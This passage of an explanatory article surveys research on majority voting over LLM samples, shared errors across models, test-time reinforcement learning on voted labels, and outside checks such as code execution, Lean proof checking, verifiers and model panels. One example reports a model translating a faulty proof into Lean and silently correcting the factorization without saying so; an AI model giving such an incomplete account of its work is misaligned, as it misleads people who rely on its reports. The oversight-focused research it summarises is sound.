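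So the collision index isn't a reason to turn reasoning off. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got 94.8 percent of problems right in a single attempt with reasoning, using about 5,250 tokens. A vote over eight attempts without reasoning got 89.4 percent right and used about 9,600 tokens.

### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. They call this a self-consistent error and tested for it with 15 samples per question. These errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew.

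Any method that treats disagreement between samples as a warning will also miss self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. According to Althoubi, its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The second score is below chance (0.5) almost by definition, because an error repeated in every sample has the lowest possible entropy and can at best tie with a right answer. A tie counts as half, so if 92 percent of right answers were also unanimous, the expected AUROC would be half of 0.92, or 0.46.

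Agreement short of unanimity can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases. The majority answer was right in 52 percent of those cases, compared with 48 percent of all cases, so high agreement was little evidence that an answer was correct.

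The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate, and its sampled answers agreed with each other less often. When it wrote out its steps, 28 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, though each wrote their own prompt. Some of the agreement between participants' results reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35 percent of them. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or seemed to have the wrong official answer.

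If a wrong answer is attractive, other models should choose it too. Ding gave the same questions to three Claude models. There were 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when their general preferences for certain letters would predict about 5. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12, which could be chance. But Tan and colleagues found that models rarely shared self-consistent errors. The number of possible answers may explain some of the difference, since two models that are wrong on a four-option question have only three wrong options to choose from.

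Voting can also strengthen errors unrelated to tempting content. Byerly and Khashabi (2024) report in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* that on tasks with very long inputs, voting amplifies errors caused by where the relevant information appears.

### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over 64 samples on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Bahuguna had predicted a rate of at least a third before analysing 151 of the questions, and the prediction held for both models.

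Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama. This can happen because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Suppose a model is right 10 percent of the time on three questions and 60 percent of the time on a fourth, for an average of 22.5 percent. A vote over many samples will get the first three wrong and the fourth right, which lowers accuracy on three of the four questions but raises the average to 25 percent.

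The vote is therefore still the better choice for getting as many right answers as possible, though the gain hardly justifies 64 times the computation. On the 151 questions alone, Qwen gained nothing. Llama's results are less informative because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Bahuguna also tried to include three reasoning models, but at an affordable limit on output length they were unavailable or often failed to finish an answer.

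Bahuguna then tested whether agreement could show which questions needed a full vote. The procedure drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took the full vote. This reduced the number of samples by 37 percent for Qwen and left its accuracy almost unchanged at 36.8 percent. Agreement is useful for deciding when to stop sampling, since a lopsided vote rarely changes, but much less useful for deciding whether the winning answer is right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer was right 52.5 percent of the time.

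### What agreement on a wrong answer consists of

Samples could agree on a wrong answer simply because the question makes that answer very probable. They could also agree because something else ties together the samples in a particular run. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate the two using Ding's data. For each run in which the majority was wrong, they estimated the model's preferences on that question from the *other* runs. They then simulated independent votes with those preferences and calculated

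φ = agreement in simulated wrong votes / agreement in actual wrong votes

If the actual samples agree 90 percent of the time and the simulated ones 72 percent, φ is 0.8, which means a fixed preference accounts for four fifths of the agreement.

For the GPT-4.1 models, φ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly reproduced only 34 to 55 percent of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models, with four runs of 32 votes per question, and φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and test. The excess over 1 comes from estimating preferences from so few runs.

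This difference between OpenAI's models and the open ones could come from the sampling procedures as well as the models themselves. Each open model received the same prompt every time, so its samples were independent draws from the same probabilities, and φ should be close to 1. The course participants wrote their own prompts, which could change the most likely wrong answer from one run to the next and make it harder to predict from other runs. When Zhang and colleagues let the answer probabilities vary between runs, the simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

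The open-model results show that a model's strong preference for a wrong answer is enough to make its samples agree on it, even if the samples don't influence one another. The calculation takes that preference as given, so it can't be used to determine whether the preference comes from common training text, a misleading cue or a badly written question.

### Giving confident samples more weight

A natural improvement is to count confident samples more heavily. In confidence-weighted voting, each sample adds its confidence c_i to its answer's total:

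â = arg max_a Σ c_i · 1[a_i = a]

Suppose three samples give 10 cents as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, each with a confidence of 0.5, and two give 5 cents, each with a confidence of 0.9. The confidences add up to 1.5 for 10 cents and 1.8 for 5 cents, so 5 cents wins even though fewer samples gave it.

Althoubi tested seven ways of setting the weights, including token probabilities, answer length and a trained combination of six signals. With eight models and five tests, this gave 280 combinations. None was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, five passed the usual 5 percent threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

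The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5 percent of the time, so the weights rarely changed the answer. When the votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. With only eight samples per problem and few disagreements, the study could have missed a small benefit from weighting, but its results make a large one unlikely for these models.

Bahuguna's results suggest why confidence helps so little. He compared the probability of the option letter Qwen2.5-7B wrote with that of the next most probable letter. Even in samples whose answer differed from the majority's, the written letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable. The chain of thought apparently makes one letter almost certain before the model writes it, whichever answer it reaches.

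Across all questions, right answers had very high confidence about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Among samples for the *same* question, Bahuguna found no reliable difference. Voting chooses between answers to one question, so confidence that mainly reflects how easy the question is can't improve the choice. Yuan and colleagues' internal error probe had a similar weakness.

There are more accurate ways to choose an answer, however. Marina and colleagues trained a small program to rank the candidate answers using five features, including their share of the votes, how close they were in meaning to the other answers, and how similar the reasoning behind them was. With 99 samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on three tests was 3.6 to 8.0 percent higher, in relative terms, than the plain vote's. On PopQA, which asks about people and things that are often obscure,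 it was more accurate with 18 samples than the plain vote was with 99.

Some of that gain may come from recognizing different wordings of the same answer, which a plain vote counts separately. This wouldn't help when the answers are numbers or option letters. The program also learned from questions with known answers, which a plain vote doesn't use. Marina and colleagues didn't report separate results for questions where the samples shared one dominant mistake.

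### Training a model on its own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the majority vote to train the model. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method needs no answer key, so developers can use it on questions nobody has solved.

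Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this training raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 19.3 to 57.6 percent. The starting score looks too low. The model solved only 53 percent of MATH-500 before training, while the 8B version without reasoning solved 84 percent in Althoubi's study. Some of the gain may therefore have come from training partly correcting a problem with the set-up.

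The method can work even when the label is wrong, through what *TRUER* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". Suppose 20 percent of attempts are right, 30 percent make the most common mistake, and 50 percent give other wrong answers. The mistake becomes the label, but the other wrong answers still correctly get no reward, so half of all attempts get the correct reward. This protection weakens as more attempts make the same mistake. If 90 percent do, at most 10 percent of attempts get the correct reward.

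Training can entrench a shared error. In case B of the hundred-writers example, 40 percent of answers are right and 45 percent make the same mistake. If we assume, for simplicity, that each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer, the mistake becomes more common with every round.

| Round | Shared mistake | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% |
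| 3 | 87% | 10% |

In case A, where the wrong answers scatter, the same three rounds would raise the right answer's share from 40 to 84 percent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

Lin and colleagues looked for this by tracking how three small models did on individual problems during training. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the models already solved 44.5 percent of problems reliably. They got worse at another 21.6 percent during training, and only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved. The decline was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which got worse at 53.8 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B.

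The clearest sign of entrenchment is that right answers that began with substantial support lost most of it. While Llama's majority answers on MATH-500 were still changing from step to step, 41.1 percent of its samples were right, but only 3.3 percent were right once the majority answers had settled. Llama rarely recovered on problems where its answers had got worse.

Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the reported lasting decline on more than half the problems. The overall score may come from an earlier point in training. Lin and colleagues also didn't compare these losses with those from training on the true answers, which might also lower accuracy on some problems.

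Lin and colleagues used GRPO, with which a model learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward, so training on the most common answer leaves a mistake unchanged if every sample makes it. The training does more harm when the most common answer is wrong but a sizeable minority of samples are right, because it can shrink that minority.

Lin and colleagues tried to protect those minority answers. Their method reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. For Llama, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. It also raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points over ordinary training on the vote, depending on the model.

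Wang and colleagues instead weaken the training signal when the vote is close, because another set of samples might produce a different winner. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it addresses only the noise from taking a limited number of samples. It can't distinguish a decisive vote for a wrong answer from one for a right answer, and they conclude that doing so generally requires information from outside the model.

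## Programs, proof checkers and other models as outside checks

A check from outside the model's own reasoning can provide the information that a vote lacks. It could consist of running a program, checking a formal proof, or asking a trained verifier or a second model. Its value depends on how often it passes wrong answers. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

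Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and a check passes 95 percent of its right answers. If the check passes 10 percent of the wrong ones, an answer that passes is right about 96 percent of the time. If it passes 90 percent of the wrong ones, because it makes the same mistakes as the model, the figure is only about 71 percent. So a check helps against a mistake caused by a misleading cue only if the same cue doesn't also make the check pass the mistake.

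| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | Slips in calculation, missed or double-counted cases | A wrong condition written into the program |
| Formal proof checker | Any step that doesn't follow | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Trained verifier | Errors like those it learned from, even in ordinary prose | Unfamiliar errors and plausible false steps |
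| Second model | Any mistake it doesn't share, including a misread question | Mistakes it shares |

### Replacing the result of a vote

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared several of these checks on 150 problems from five recent mathematics contests. They used three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model first took a majority vote over 16 sampled answers to each problem, and these votes were right 78.4 percent of the time on average.

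When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples 43 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 32 to 56 percent). In the other cases, no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

The researchers therefore tested three methods that produce new answers. Each used eight more attempts at the problem, and a new answer replaced the one chosen by vote only if enough of the eight attempts agreed on it. In the first method, the same model reasoned again. In the second, it wrote programs, which the researchers ran. In the third, a different model attempted the problem. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two rows are averages over three pairs of models, calculated from the paper's results.

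| Source of the new attempts | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model changed only 1 percent of the votes at the loosest setting and none at the two strictest. In 31 percent of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts repeated the wrong answer. When the model wrote programs instead, this happened in only 11 percent, which suggests that writing a program leads a model away from some of its usual mistakes.

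At the loosest setting, programs corrected 2.8 answers per 100 and made 0.7 correct ones wrong. At the strictest setting, where six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 and made none wrong. But the programs changed few votes, and the changes there came from only eight problems, so the true rate of new errors may not be zero. Many programs also failed to produce a usable answer.

A more accurate second model brought the largest gains, but a developer who has such a model could use it alone. By themselves, R1-8B got 69.6 percent right, gpt-oss-20b 81.3 percent, and Qwen3-30B 84.2 percent. Letting Qwen3-30B overrule R1-8B raised accuracy to 83.6 percent at best. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B samples, without R1-8B's 16 samples, got 84.0 percent right.

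The best combination started from gpt-oss-20b's vote and allowed Qwen3-30B's answer to override it. It got 86.0 percent of the problems right, 1.8 points more than Qwen3-30B alone, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.4. Combining models may help a little, but 150 problems are too few to confirm it.

### What running a program changes

Ma and Zhang told the models to write programs that work out the answer, for example by trying every possibility, rather than programs that just print a number. For the bat-and-ball problem, such a program could try every price for the ball from 0 to 110 cents and keep only a price at which the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball and the two together cost 110. This rules out 10 cents and leaves 5. The computer tests every price the same way, so the easy split of $1.10 into a dollar and ten cents doesn't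 affect the result.

In an earlier experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers separated the effect of running a program from the effect of writing one. They either ran the model's programs or asked the model to predict what the same programs would print. Running the programs replaced 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions replaced none. The comparison is fair because the programs were identical, but the 15 votes came from only five problems, so this is weak evidence that execution matters.

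Running a program can't correct the conditions the model puts into it. If the model writes that the bat costs 100 cents, when the problem says it costs 100 cents more than the ball, the program will calculate correctly from that condition and still give the wrong answer of 10 cents for the ball.

### How a proof checker rejects a plausible step

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It doesn't matter how convincing a step looks or how often similar steps appear in textbooks.

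van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, document a case in which this exposed an error. Take any m positive whole numbers, the largest of which is L, and any stretch of the number line of length 2L. The problem asks how many of the numbers we can always pair with a multiple of themselves in that stretch without using any multiple twice. The answer is 2√m, rounded up, or m if that is smaller.

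OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro found the main strategy, which is to split the stretch into halves and assign each number two of its multiples, one from each half. Suppose s of the numbers have, between them, p multiples in the lower half and q in the upper half. If no two numbers get the same two multiples, then pq is at least s, so p + q is at least 2√s. But in one case, the model's rule gave different numbers the same two multiples, so the argument failed.

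For example, suppose the stretch runs from 0 to 30, the numbers include 3, 6 and 15, and the proof has already paired 15 with itself. A natural rule gives each number its nearest multiples on either side of 15, but then 3 and 6 both get 12 and 18. Lean accepts the argument only with a proof that no two numbers share both multiples, and no such proof exists for this rule.

Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, detected the gap while translating the draft into Lean and found a rule that works. In the small example, this rule gives 3 the multiples 9 and 21 instead. The mathematicians discovered the draft's error only after the Lean proof was finished, and had to translate that proof back into ordinary mathematics to learn how Aristotle had avoided it.

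Such a check is valuable because many AI proofs written without one are wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had 200 candidate solutions to Erdős's problems graded, and only 6.5 percent were "meaningfully correct". A Lean check also doesn't require a person to understand the proof first. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the difficulty of optimization problems, with a Lean certificate, although apparently nobody had yet understood the proof.

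### Correct proofs of a different statement

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and that version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

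Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A faulty statement that happens to be true is harder to notice, because it can have a valid proof. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three faulty statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The AI kept restructuring its proofs until a person constructed counterexamples that showed the statements themselves were wrong.

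The formal statement may also cover only part of a result. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture about multiplicity in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

Even with the right statement, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument behind it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

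x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

The proof factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the left side equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but someone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would have learned a false factorization.

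They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't confirm every step of the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

The same proof also shows that a correct answer can disappoint the people who asked. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", that is, predict infinite speed at some point. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof produces a blow-up by applying a carefully designed external force. The official wording of the problem allows this, but most experts had in mind a fluid without such a force, and other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method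 can't work without one. OpenAI's model didn't misread the problem, but Lean could not have revealed that the experts cared about a different one.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, sorts formal statements that are unfaithful to the intended problem by the source of the error. The person or model formalizing a clear statement may get it wrong, the original may leave out a detail, or the original may not be what its writer intended. An omitted detail is close to a hidden constraint. The published wording of Erdős problem 728 was vague, so when Aristotle first solved it, it wasn't clear that the system had solved the intended version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle proved the intended version two days later.

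To decide whether to walk or drive to the car wash 50 metres away, a model could write a program that compares travel times. Walking at 5 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds, while driving, including getting in and parking, might take two minutes. The program would correctly print "walk" as the faster option. Running it won't show that the car is still at home unless the model has included the car's arrival as a condition. A model that thinks of this condition will probably answer correctly without the program.

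### Verifiers that score each step

Most solutions are in ordinary language, which neither Python nor Lean can check directly. Developers can train a verifier to read such a solution and estimate whether it is right. An outcome verifier gives one score for the answer or the solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step. Developers can use verifiers to supply rewards in training and to choose among several solutions when a model answers a question.

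An outcome verifier may pass a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. *PRIME* (2026), a test of verifiers in mathematics and engineering, includes a set of such solutions and reports that one verifier, Sci-Verifier, judged only 9 percent of them correctly. Simple rule-based checkers can make the opposite error and reject a right answer. In one example from *PRIME*, a checker rejected a right answer because it was written "4pi" instead of "4π".

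Scoring each step should help, but only if the verifier can recognize a bad step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested verifiers on solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, using mistakes that leading models had made. The weaker verifiers missed the mistakes because they marked nearly every step as correct. If a verifier passes every step, its approval doesn't change the odds that a given step is correct.

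One improvement is to leave exact work, such as checking calculations, to a program. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) added a symbolic checker to a process reward model, which raised the model's score for judging solution steps on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 62.1 to 69.8 out of 100. The program can check that a calculation is valid, but the reward model still has to judge whether it was the right calculation to do.

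A model can also act as a verifier without special training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit by imagining that a model keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

In the example at the start of this section, the better check has a gain of about 26 points and the worse one a gain of about 1 point.

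Models gained least when they checked their own solutions and most when a model from another family checked them. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions written by itself or by others in its family. A separate self-check may also add little for strong reasoning models because they already check their work as they go. Phrases that suggest such checking, such as "let me check", appeared in 96 percent of solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

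### How often different models make the same mistake

A model from another company is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. To measure this, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Their measure resembles the collision index, but compares two models instead of two samples from one.

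One study compared the published answers of 71 models on Helm, a set of multiple-choice tests from Stanford, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

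Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Shared mistakes distort tests in which one model grades another. If both choose the same wrong option, the grader marks it as right, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

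Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also covers the questions models get right:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but made their errors independently. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would both be right 81 percent of the time and share a wrong answer another 0.3 percent of the time. If they actually agree 95 percent of the time, κ is (0.95 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its choice.)

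By this measure, too, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, and graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. The preference for similar models remained after Goel and colleagues took accuracy into account.

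### What the agreement of several models is worth

Suppose three models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9 percent of the time and all three are wrong 0.1 percent of the time, so the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 729 to 1. Now suppose all three make the same tempting mistake on 5 percent of the questions, which accounts for half of each model's errors, and their other errors are still independent. Each model is as accurate as before, but the odds fall to about 16 to 1. Adding more such models could never raise the accuracy of a vote above 95 percent.

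Models can share a mistake without copying each other. If they learned from much of the same text, or from different texts by people who made the same mistake, part of their agreement is that mistake counted several times.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated the loss for models that judge which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average error rate as

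n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

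As in Althoubi's study, faulty answer keys could explain part of this. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the key made little difference, but they report this for the ten less accurate judges, and a few faulty labels would matter more for judges that rarely err. Faulty answers seem to explain little of the shared error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models estimated quantities. The models' errors had correlations of about 0.65 by the study's more robust measures, and removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers hardly changed the size of the shared error.

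Other studies found similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. The human figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

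### Choosing a second model

Lu and colleagues' results favour a checker from another model family, but newer studies suggest that family is a poor guide to which models share errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) predicted that a Gemma model would share fewer errors with a Qwen model than another Qwen model would, but found that it did not. Across six set-ups, the gain from replacing the first model's verdicts ranged from 3 points where the errors overlapped most to 10 points where they overlapped least.

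A weaker model can be a more independent check. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But independence isn't enough by itself. A vote among six leading and five small judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The best results for a panel come from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared three ways to choose an answer: taking a majority vote among the solutions, having Qwen3-235B score them, and taking the most common answer from four models, each from a different company, that each solved the problem once.

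| Method | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Same model scores its solutions | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Panel of four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| At least one of the 12 is right | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

The panel also matched the best of four trained verifiers on mathematics and beat them on science questions. The table compares the panel with the model that wrote the solutions, not with the panel's best member, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Ma and Zhang's results. Qwen3-235B's scores are suspiciously low. Guessing would give 25 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.9 percent with a vote in Bahuguna's tests. If the set-up lowered Qwen3-235B's scores, the other models had more errors to correct.

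Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, which no method based on their agreement can detect. This happened on none of the AIME problems, 3 percent of the GPQA questions and 14 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions. Shared mistakes or faulty answer keys are more likely explanations for the MMLU-Pro figure than Liu's, which is that multiple choice forces wrong answers to coincide. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if all four models were wrong and guessed at random, they would agree only about once in 700 times.

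Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel on a small set of questions with trusted answers before relying on its agreement. The test would show how often the panel's members make the same mistakes, at least on similar questions.
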